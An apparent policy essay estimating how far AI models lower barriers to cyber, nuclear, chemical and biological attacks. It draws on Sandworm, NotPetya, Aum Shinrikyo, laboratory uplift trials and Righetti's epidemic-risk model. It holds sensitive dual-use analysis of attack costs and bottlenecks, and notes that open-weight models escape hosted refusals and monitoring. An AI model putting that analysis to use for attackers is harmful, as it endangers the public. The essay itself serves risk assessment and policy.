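The American government has attributed two attacks on Ukraine's grid to a unit of Russian military intelligence that researchers call Sandworm. On 23 December 2015 the attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and an American electricity industry group found that the attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. They needed that time to learn how each company ran its equipment. Engineers restored the power within about six hours by going to the substations and switching it on by hand.

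If each customer-hour without electricity cost $10, a figure invented for illustration, a six-hour blackout for 225,000 customers would cost $13.5 million. More than 70 such attacks would be needed to reach the $1 billion in California's definition. A longer blackout in winter could have been far more serious, but the attackers would have had to stop engineers from restoring power.

In December 2016, a year after it first caused a power outage in Ukraine, Sandworm attacked a large substation near Kyiv with software written to operate electrical equipment. Part of the city lost power for about an hour. A 2019 analysis by Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded that the attackers had probably meant to cause lasting physical damage, but that part of their software didn't work. The outage was shorter than the first, even though Sandworm was a well-funded state unit that had experience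 of Ukraine's grid and had spent months preparing.

AI could shorten some of this preparation. A model can read stolen manuals in any language and write specialised software much faster than a person. The rehearsals would be harder to replace, because the attackers had no full copy of the Ukrainian grid to practise on, and a trial on the real one might have exposed them. In Cooling Tower, a model completed an attack on a simulated industrial system, but the attack has only seven steps and the simulation has no engineers to restore power.

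### NotPetya

Sandworm caused far more damage in 2017 with software that spread by itself. The group broke into the small Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, a popular accounting program, and used the program's updates to deliver the software to customers. On 27 June the software, which became known as NotPetya, began spreading from computer to computer and making their data unusable. Within hours it had reached companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild its network of about 45,000 computers. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, ten times California's threshold.

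The attackers' computing power had almost no effect on the size of the damage. The attack took little labour because they did limited work in advance and the victims' own computers carried out the rest.

NotPetya also required less knowledge of each victim than the attacks on the grid. The attackers had to understand particular equipment to cut the power and keep it off, but to destroy data they needed only software that ran on a kind of computer used almost everywhere. They could not control the damage, which also reached Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. A government or a criminal gang usually has reasons to avoid such indiscriminate damage. Somebody who wants to harm as many people as possible does not, and can therefore use an attack that requires less knowledge of its targets.

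NotPetya's attackers still needed access to a supplier that thousands of organisations trusted. The security company ESET found that they had been tampering with M.E.Doc's updates since at least April 2017, and nobody had stopped them for more than two months. They also used a powerful attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and someone else had leaked. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, but many organisations had not installed it, and NotPetya could spread in other ways from a single unpatched machine to the rest of a network.

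A model that can find and exploit new flaws would give more attackers the technical means that Sandworm got from a leak, but it would not automatically give them access through a trusted supplier or make their malware spread well. NotPetya is not publicly known to have directly killed anyone, so a single attack of this kind could pass the billion-dollar threshold and still fall far short of millions of deaths. To kill millions, an attack would have to disable something people can't live without, in many places at once, and for longer than emergency supplies last.

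### What protects the targets now

AI has mainly reduced the need for technical skill and labour. In 2025, novices in RAND's study could almost never complete the harder attacks, but by the following spring an agent could do the same work for a few dollars. Once a model such as GPT-6 Astra is inside an unmonitored network, the network's complexity probably won't stop it. For now, users of hosted models have to get past refusals and monitoring. Haigh expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that such models trail the frontier by four to six months.

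It is less clear that access has become a smaller obstacle. Models find flaws that attackers can use, but defenders can find and repair the same flaws, and AISI has not yet shown how reliably the newest models can break into a well-protected network from outside. The need to know a particular installation still seems to be a serious obstacle to physical sabotage, although the evidence comes mostly from attacks that people carried out without AI. It is a much smaller obstacle for an attacker willing to destroy data wherever their malware spreads.

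What defenders do mainly determines whether an intruder stays hidden and how far the damage spreads. They can watch for intruders at night, install software fixes quickly, divide their networks so that one infected computer can't reach all the others, and keep working backups and manual controls. These measures cost money every year, and organisations vary greatly in how well they carry them out. An attacker who has to disable one well-run power company faces all of these defences, but one who will accept any victim can look for an organisation that has neglected them. At $168 an attempt, trying a hundred organisations would cost about $17,000.

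The organisation whose security matters most may be one that few people have heard of. NotPetya damaged Maersk and other global companies after reaching them through updates from the makers of M.E.Doc, a smaller company with far less money for security.

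## Materials and laboratory skill for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

A software attack needs no physical materials, but a nuclear, chemical or biological attack requires someone to obtain materials, turn them into a weapon and get it to the victims. A language model can only give advice about these steps. That advice is of little use to an attacker who can't get the materials, and much more useful to one who lacks only knowledge.

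### A bomb design without the material for a bomb

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the American government, asked two physicists to design a nuclear bomb using only public sources. Both had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. The laboratory wanted to know how hard the task would be for the "Nth country", the next state to try to get the bomb. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The remaining pair finished a design by the end of that year, after about three person-years of work (National Security Archive, 2025). A State Department notice called it a "workable nuclear weapons design".

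Nobody outside the government can check that claim, because censors removed almost all of the laboratory's evaluation from the published report (Wellerstein, 2012, *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*). In the few surviving sentences, Livermore's reviewers say that their own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and that confidence in the expected force of the explosion seemed unwarranted. The best evidence for the design is one physicist's recollection, decades later, that a senior colleague had told them the bomb would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suspects that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

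The physicists also had advantages that most people lack. They could use the laboratory's computers, and they ranked in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that any three physicists could have done the same. The laboratory's managers let the physicists communicate with their supervisors only in writing, for fear that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might reveal information. The managers evidently believed that experienced designers knew useful things that were not in the public literature.

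If a downloaded model could now correctly do everything these physicists did, its user would have a design but no material to build it from. The experiment's report estimated that a reactor and processing plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, and that running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. At today's prices, that is roughly $600 million to build and $100 million a year to run, compared with three years of a physicist's salary for the design. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction, as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

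The world has plenty of weapons-usable nuclear material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the independent International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that at the beginning of 2025 there were about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, not counting fuel that had been in a reactor, and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. A hundred-thousandth of the total would be 18 kg, and a bomb needs several kilograms, according to Bostrom. The material is hard to get because few owners hold it and they guard it. Only 20 states have at least a kilogram, down from 40 in 2005, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Security*. NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* counts 25 countries that have removed all their highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium over the past two decades. These figures don't depend on how many people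 have a capable AI model. A private group would still have to steal the material or get it from a government.

The design may be a smaller obstacle for terrorists than for states, though even a crude bomb needs fissile material. Livermore asked its physicists to design a bomb that would matter in a war, which in practice meant about a dozen kilotons. Wellerstein notes that a terrorist could kill enough people with a far smaller one. Robert Selden, one of the physicists, later said a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

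None of this applies to the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says these are present in more than 150 countries. They can contaminate a place but can't produce a nuclear explosion. Cleaning up a city centre might well cost more than California's billion-dollar threshold, but the contamination would not kill millions of people.

### What Aum Shinrikyo got for its money

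Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway, also looked into nuclear weapons. It bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It got much further with chemical and biological weapons, and it remains the best-documented case of a private group with large resources trying to kill large numbers of people.

By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives an estimate of $1 billion for its wealth. Bleek says it was willing to spend millions of dollars on these weapons and built substantial facilities to make them. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Few people who download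 a model will have comparable resources or training.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of whom were in prison awaiting execution. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The study's summary, reproduced in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), calls the biological programme a failure. The cult sprayed large quantities of material in and around Tokyo on several occasions and apparently harmed nobody, not even members who accidentally inhaled it.

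CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) counts 20 deaths from the chemical programme's two sarin attacks, one in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the other in the Tokyo subway. Sources disagree about how many people the subway attack injured. Olson (1999) gives just under 3,800, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment, some for only a few hours. A newspaper column that Wittes quotes gives 6,252. On Olson's figures, the attack very probably passes California's threshold. The chemical programme still fell far short of the apocalypse that Aum's leader wanted to bring about.

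Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes to the skills they required. A trained chemist can "follow the recipe", he said, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The cult's chief biologist was a virologist with little experience of bacteria. CNAS adds that in the early 1990s Aum could buy suitable chemical equipment and materials on the open market. Japan had no law against making poison gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to ban chemical weapons and control trade in some of the ingredients. Nearly every country is now a member, so a similar group would find it harder to get supplies today.

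Danzig's distinction suggests that a language model could help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones, because more of the necessary knowledge can be written down. But a poison harms only the people it reaches, so killing a thousand times as many people requires making far more of it and delivering it to far more places, which takes more materials, premises and helpers. Aum struggled to deliver even the quantities it had. A lack of resources is therefore much more likely to prevent a chemical attack that kills millions than one that kills dozens.

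Many of Aum's problems came from how it was organised. About a dozen people in the inner circle did the key work, which kept the programmes secret but shut out members and outsiders who might have had the right skills. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, Aum assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities.

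A capable model running on Aum's own hardware might have eased the conflict between secrecy and skill, because it could have answered technical questions without the cult having to recruit an expert who might go to the police. It is less clear that the leaders would have listened to it. Before one of its first biological attacks, Aum tested its product on mice, which showed no ill effects, and then released it anyway.

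Bleek finds this record both reassuring and worrying. Fixing any one of Aum's known biological mistakes would probably not have been enough, because several other failures would likely have followed. But the cult was often inept, and a more careful group might avoid many of the same errors. Aum also kept trying for years after each failure. Asahara reportedly concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

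### Why biology is the disputed case

Biological materials are harder to guard than plutonium. Dangerous organisms occur in nature, and a small sample can multiply. Hospitals, universities and food companies use much of the equipment needed to make a biological weapon for their ordinary work. Laboratories lock up dangerous samples, and companies that make DNA to order can check their customers, but the need for materials does not limit biological weapons to a few states. If most people with a capable model cannot make such a weapon, the main reason must be that they lack the skill.

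Bleek knows of only two attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these suggest that experience counted for more than money. Aum had great wealth but little relevant skill, and its biological weapons killed nobody. The American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender, already had the training, the laboratory and access to the organism, though the FBI never proved its case against him in court.

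Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge. Olvera gives the example of moving liquid between containers. Written instructions may specify doing this gently, but how gently depends on the material and the equipment, and researchers learn this by watching others and failing repeatedly. They also learn to notice early signs that an experiment is going wrong. A beginner working alone may lose weeks of work and never find out why.

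Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, makes the sceptical case from the history of weapons programmes. Her main example is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory received detailed instructions and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took another three years. The whole transfer took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

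She divides tacit knowledge by who holds it. Individuals have personal knowledge, which they may use without being aware of it, even when it is essential to the work. Teams have communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have working habits that help or hinder learning. In her view, a model's written answer only adds explicit information, and a beginner can't tell when it is wrong. She also says that secret programmes tend to begin with little expertise and then organise themselves in ways that make learning harder, as Aum did.

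The Soviet example is a limited guide to what small groups could do. The factory was trying to produce a military weapon reliably and in bulk, which an attacker who wanted to start a single outbreak would not need to do. The factory's staff also couldn't get immediate answers from the designers at any hour. Written instructions were not enough for them, but we can't tell from this history what they would have achieved if they had also had an adviser who was always available.

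The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* takes the opposite view, that current models can help users work through instructions and find out what went wrong, and can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience". The report says that laboratories, trained staff, equipment and experimental testing are still barriers, but that they "are weakening".

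The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of tacit knowledge. An experienced colleague can put some of it into words when a beginner asks why an experiment failed. A model can do this too, and can look at a photograph of the result. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that this kind of knowledge exists, but accuses other analysts of treating it as the whole of tacit knowledge. No model can pass on a steady hand or a team's shared experience by explaining it. The important question is how much of a beginner's difficulty a good answer could solve, and neither historical cases nor a list of what models can do will settle it.

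Practitioners also disagree. A commenter on Olvera's essay who has worked with DNA thinks it exaggerates. In their experience, most materials tolerate imperfect technique, and students learn to spot common measurement errors in introductory courses. The commenter also attributes Aum's failures to "freakish incompetence" that others might not repeat, and mentions a more methodical attack by another sect in 1984. That attack made several hundred people in Oregon ill but killed nobody.

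Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's other objection is that threat assessments look at only one stage of the work, usually the earliest. A biological weapon requires several stages, each with its own skills, and failure at any of them ruins the whole attempt. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing them all is

$$P(\text{all stages}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

In a hypothetical attack with five stages and a 50% chance of success at each, about 3% of attempts succeed. A model that raises the chance to 70% at one stage increases the overall success rate to only just over 4%. If it raises the chance to 70% at all five, the overall rate rises to 17%, more than five times the original. Modest help at every stage can therefore matter more than excellent help at one. If the attacker has no chance of completing one of the stages, improving the others makes no difference.

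### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The developers' filters for dangerous biological questions were switched off, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

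Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they made was harmless and can't copy itself unaided. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions and no help except safety training. Participants had to work out a method and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

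The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

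The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. An improvement of more than 2.6 times per task looks unlikely for these models and users.

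If AI made people 1.42 times as likely to finish each of the three central tasks, and the tasks were independent, people with AI would be 2.9 times as likely to finish all three. The same statistical model estimated that they were only 1.32 times as likely to finish the whole sequence. The results therefore show no sign that small gains multiplied from task to task, but nine completions are too few to rule that out.

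AI helped most with growing cells. About 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistically significant across all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn this extra progress into more successes, but the trial can't show whether that would happen.

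The internet group's results count somewhat against the sceptics. More than half of these beginners managed to grow cells with the help of search engines and videos, although many experts had assumed that this depended on the kind of skill people learn from a mentor. Five of the beginners completed all three central tasks. Lack of training stopped most people, but a few acquired a good deal of laboratory skill by themselves over eight weeks.

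Other results support the sceptics. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. For assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences or supplies, errors that beginners were unlikely to notice. Over the weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

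Computing power did not limit any of them. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in the eight weeks, which would cost less than $3 at Mistral's price for Large 4 output.

An attacker would face several difficulties that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and let participants do them separately rather than as parts of one project. The participants did not have to hide their work, handle a dangerous organism or deliver anything to a victim. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that a beginner could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone.

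In other respects the trial was harder than real life. Participants couldn't study outside the sessions and had only four hours of training in using the models, while somebody with a strong motive might work longer hours for a year or more. The trial's models are also old now, and by October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial that gave beginners models released that year. RAND's hacking trial found little benefit from chatbots, but within months an agent completed the same challenges by itself. A similar change in biology would require an agent that could do the physical work, so it would probably be slower.

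### Experts, and work done on a computer

Other studies have tested different people or tasks. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten beginners to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory. Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training to plan laboratory work on paper, and published the results in the system cards (safety reports) for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

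| Study | Participants | Work | Result with AI, compared with people without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 beginners | Laboratory | Slightly better, not statistically significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Laboratory | About 1.4 times the success per task (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Beginners | Computer only | 4.2 times the accuracy (2.6 to 6.9) |
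| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists | Written plan | About twice the score |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Biologists | Written plan | Average score of 0.64, compared with 0.37 |

AI's effects are much larger on written and computer-based tasks than on laboratory work. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran (2026) likewise concludes that AI helps substantially with computational biology but does not yet help novices significantly with hands-on tasks.

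The beginners in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert results existed, but they scored lower than the models did on their own. A user can avoid this in computer-based work by leaving the task to the model, but somebody still has to carry out the instructions in a laboratory, where a misunderstanding can spoil weeks of work.

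Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the gap between their results and the models' high scores on biology tests. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may accept a wrong answer that an expert would reject.

This suggests that people with some training might gain more from a model than beginners. An early OpenAI trial with GPT-4, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), found a similar pattern. Fifty experts and 50 students answered questions in writing about making a biological threat. AI raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. However, in a small trial by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, *Foundation models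 may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), trained biologists working outside their own field did slightly worse with AI, partly because the models' false claims misled them.

The experts did better in Anthropic's trials, but graders judged none of the plans in the Mythos Preview trial fully viable. A higher score on a plan with a fatal mistake may not mean that an attacker is closer to success, but it could also mean that the next model needs to correct only one or two more mistakes. The scores alone don't show which is true, and graders can't find every practical problem by reading a plan.

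No published trial seems to have tested whether AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because they already have much of the skill that beginners lack and know how to check a model's answers. Modest help from AI could get some of them past the remaining obstacles well before it made a beginner dangerous. There are far fewer trained biologists than people who could download a model, so the number of capable people would grow from a small base.

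### Paying somebody else to do the laboratory work

People who lack laboratory skill can sometimes pay others to do laboratory work for them. Contract laboratories carry out experiments for a fee, and automated laboratories use robots for some or all of it. In the most automated laboratories, the customer sends instructions by computer and receives data or a finished sample.

If a laboratory service ran the experiments, its staff or machines would handle the liquids and keep the cultures clean. The customer would still have to decide what to order, judge whether the results were right and choose the next experiment, but models already help a great deal with these tasks, which can be done at a computer. A model and a capable contractor could in principle supply most of the skills a beginner lacks, at least for harmless work. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not hold for models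 connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

Present systems are well short of this. According to Olvera, drug companies and wealthy research laboratories do run automated equipment, but experts have to use their tacit knowledge to calibrate it for each new procedure. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a report by the American National Academies, similarly finds that automated laboratories are still limited in scope and reliability, especially for complex experiments, and that physical production remains a major bottleneck, according to the summary in *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026).

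The technology is improving, though. Teran describes a science centre in Shanghai that is bringing AI molecule design, synthesis and testing under one roof, and she expects AI agents to be more closely connected to laboratory systems within months. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed thought general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. A robot that has learned from thousands of experiments could repeat a movement that its owner can't perform or describe.

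Contracting out also restores some of the obstacles that a downloaded model removes. A commercial laboratory charges money, keeps records and can ask what the work is for, much as a company that hosts a model can see what its customers type. Olvera argues that an attacker who outsourced part of the work would still have to do the rest, and that no legitimate laboratory would knowingly carry out the most dangerous parts. She adds that this assumes proper regulation of automated laboratories, which is not yet in place.

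A wealthy group could avoid outside providers by buying the machines and hiring people to set them up. Aum could have afforded this, but it would have had to trust the people it hired with the secret or deceive them about the purpose. If the machines no longer needed experts to calibrate them, such a group would not need the extra staff. A lone attacker with little money would still have to use a commercial provider or learn to do the work by hand.

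## How many actors remain, and how fast the number grows

A lone attacker with little money and no training is unlikely to make a biological weapon, but the people who can obtain a model also include trained biologists, rich people and unusually patient beginners. Righetti tried to estimate how many people could start an epidemic and how many would try. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His estimate leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and weapons that don't spread from person to person.

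He multiplies six numbers:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

*A* is the number of people with enough money for the equipment. *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory. *O* is the share of those who could also manage it in real life, where they would have to get the materials, avoid the police and release the virus. *R* is the share who try in a given year. *E* is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and *D* is the average number of deaths if it does.

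### From 220 million people to 89,000

Righetti cites estimates that the equipment costs between $10,000 and $100,000. To estimate how many people could pay, he multiplied the number of relevant degrees that American universities award each year by the number of graduating classes still of working age. He then removed people who couldn't afford the equipment and scaled the result up to the whole world. The figures in the table come from multiplying his central estimates.

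| Group | People with enough money | Could make a virus in a laboratory | Could also do it in real life | Number able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 19,500 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 52,000 |
| Everybody else | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 26,000 |

The last column adds up to 97,500 people. Righetti also ran a simulation 100,000 times, drawing each number at random from a range of plausible values. The median result was 89,000 people, and 90% of the results fell between 23,000 and 405,000. At the median, the resource filter excludes all but about one in 2,500 of the people with enough money.

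The laboratory figures are the least certain. Twelve experts in an earlier study put the success rate at 55 to 75% for highly skilled people and 0 to 5% for novices. Righetti also used a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The experts' median answers implied about 11% for biologists and 1% for people with a bachelor's degree, but individual answers differed by a factor of hundreds or more. In Hong and colleagues' later trial, 6.6% of beginners without AI finished the central tasks in eight weeks. Those tasks were easier than making a dangerous virus, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the survey's 1%.

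Many people would also give up. Righetti estimates that of those who spend a month on such a project, 32% would carry on for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The surveyed experts thought a person with a bachelor's degree would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after twelve. Almost two thirds of the successes would therefore come from the few who persist for at least a year. A model would increase the number of capable people most if it let them succeed in the first three to six months, before most of them stop.

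Righetti used past plots to estimate the real-life obstacles. In one database, individuals tried to get a biological agent 48 times and succeeded ten times. He assumes a somewhat higher rate, because somebody competent and patient enough to succeed in the laboratory is probably better than average at everything else. His text gives 50% for the two less trained groups, but his summary of the model uses 26%. At 50%, the total would be about 170,000, which is a small difference compared with the range of his simulation.

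### What a very good AI coach would change

Righetti then imagines AI systems much more helpful than those in any published laboratory trial. In his scenario, they let an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make an influenza virus within three months. They also help people write attack plans that government-appointed judges score at seven out of nine, compared with 3.5 in a 2023 study for teams that had only the internet. He assumes laboratory success rates would rise to 40% for biologists, 11% for people with a bachelor's degree and 1% for everybody else.

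He keeps the share who overcome the real-life obstacles the same because he assumes two effects cancel out. AI would help people with those obstacles too, but the people it newly enables to succeed in a laboratory would be less capable, on average, than those who could succeed without it. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, with a range from 206,000 to 4.9 million.

The risk rises less than the number of capable people, because the people who become capable are less likely to try. The next table shows Righetti's estimates of how likely people in each group are to try, and each group's share of the risk, calculated by multiplying his central estimates.

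| Group | Attempts per million people per year, now | The same with AI | Share of the risk now | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 0.3 | 0.3 | 76% | 21% |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 0.03 | 0.06 | 20% | 61% |
| Everybody else | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3% | 18% |

Biologists are a fifth of the people capable today but account for three quarters of the risk. With AI, most of the risk comes from people with a bachelor's degree.

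By these numbers, somebody capable would release a virus about once in 130 years now, and once in 18 years with AI. Righetti thinks about one release in five would become an epidemic. He gets this figure by multiplying three rough guesses and rounding up: a 40% chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. His estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic is therefore 0.15% now and 1.05% with AI, a sevenfold rise. He assumes that AI doubles the rate of trying in the two less trained groups. If it didn't, the risk with AI would be about 0.7%.

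Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths, based on natural epidemics. He reports 2,000 expected deaths a year now and 14,000 with AI. Multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million gives 26,000, nearly twice as many. The figures differ because he reports the median of his simulation, and a few very bad results pull the average well above it. His 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results are lognormal, as products of uncertain numbers often are, the average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should probably care more about the average.

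Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were a yearly risk of 0.1% now and 0.6% with AI, and 2,000 deaths now and 8,000 with AI. They had read Righetti's draft first, so the similarity between their estimates and Righetti's is only weak confirmation.

He also considers AI that helps people find a virus more dangerous than those already known. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, mainly because each epidemic kills more people. The number of capable people is therefore an incomplete measure of the danger, since a better model can also make each of them more destructive.

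### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a much higher figure in his 2025 essay on open-weight models, mentioned earlier. He estimated that if models can substantially help amateurs make biological weapons, releasing their weights would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping the weights private and putting strong safeguards on the hosted models. In his estimate, most of these deaths come from a small extra chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by his count killed about 30 million people. He put the extra chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year".

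At a yearly chance of 0.1%, the average would be 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take a chance of 0.33%, or one extra pandemic every 300 years, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more" than 0.1%. Greenblatt stresses that the largest events contribute much of the expected harm, so pandemics worse than COVID-19 could account for the remaining deaths. He also calls his estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists.

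Greenblatt and Righetti disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Greenblatt's 100,000 is an average, so it compares better with the average of Righetti's range, nearly 60,000, than with the reported 14,000. Greenblatt assumes about a third of Righetti's yearly probability but twelve times as many deaths per epidemic.

The next table shows how much depends on the number of competent attackers, meaning those who manage to release a virus. It uses Righetti's assumption that one release in five becomes an epidemic.

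| Competent attackers | Deaths per year if an epidemic kills 2.5 million | Deaths per year if it kills 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 years | 500 | 6,000 |
| One in 100 years | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| One in 10 years | 50,000 | 600,000 |

In the right-hand column, Greenblatt's figure corresponds to one competent attacker in 60 years. That rate is hard to distinguish from one in 600 years using historical evidence. The chance of seeing no such attacker for 50 years is 43% at the higher rate and 92% at the lower, so half a century without an attack would favour the lower rate only slightly.

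### How falling costs widen the pool

Both estimates concern attacks that need skill more than money. For a high-labour attack, which needs a great deal of computing, the number of people who can pay matters more. Suppose that the number able to spend at least *C* follows a power law:

$$N(C) = k\,C^{-a}$$

Here *k* sets the overall number, and *a* describes how quickly the number of people grows as the cost falls. Cutting the cost to a tenth multiplies the number of people by 10^*a*. With an illustrative value of 1.4 for *a*, that is a factor of about 25, compared with 10 if *a* were 1 and 100 if it were 2.

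The table starts from an invented 100,000 people who could spend $1 million on an attack.

| Cost of the attack | People who could pay, if *a* is 1.4 |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 100,000 |
| $100,000 | 2.5 million |
| $10,000 | 63 million |
| $1,000 | 1.6 billion |
| $100 | 40 billion |

The last row is impossible because it is about five times the world's population. The formula has to stop at a cost of about $300, where it already counts everybody. Growth would slow before that point, because power laws usually describe the richest people and fit the rest of the population badly. Gundlach and colleagues measured AI prices falling fivefold to tenfold a year. At those rates, the pool would grow from 100,000 people to everybody in three and a half to five years.

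Once nearly everybody can pay, the number of attackers depends on how many people want to attack and have the skill to do it. For biological weapons, the cost of the model already no longer matters much. Suppose an attacker needs $50,000 of laboratory equipment and $10,000 of computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls only from $60,000 to $51,000, and at the same value of *a* the pool grows by about a quarter. Computing for advice actually costs much less than $10,000, so the effect would be even smaller.

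Cheaper laboratory equipment would have a limited effect too. Righetti estimates that 60% of American biologists with doctorates can already afford it, along with 30% of other Americans. Even if it were free, the number of people with access to it would rise by two thirds among those biologists and a little more than threefold among other Americans, though the increase would be larger in poorer countries. The elevenfold rise in his AI scenario is due entirely to skill.

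A fall in cost may also change what kind of people can afford an attack. Terrorists tend to be younger and poorer than average, according to Righetti, so a disproportionate number of the people who can newly afford an attack may want to carry one out. If so, the number of would-be attackers with enough money would grow faster than the formula implies.

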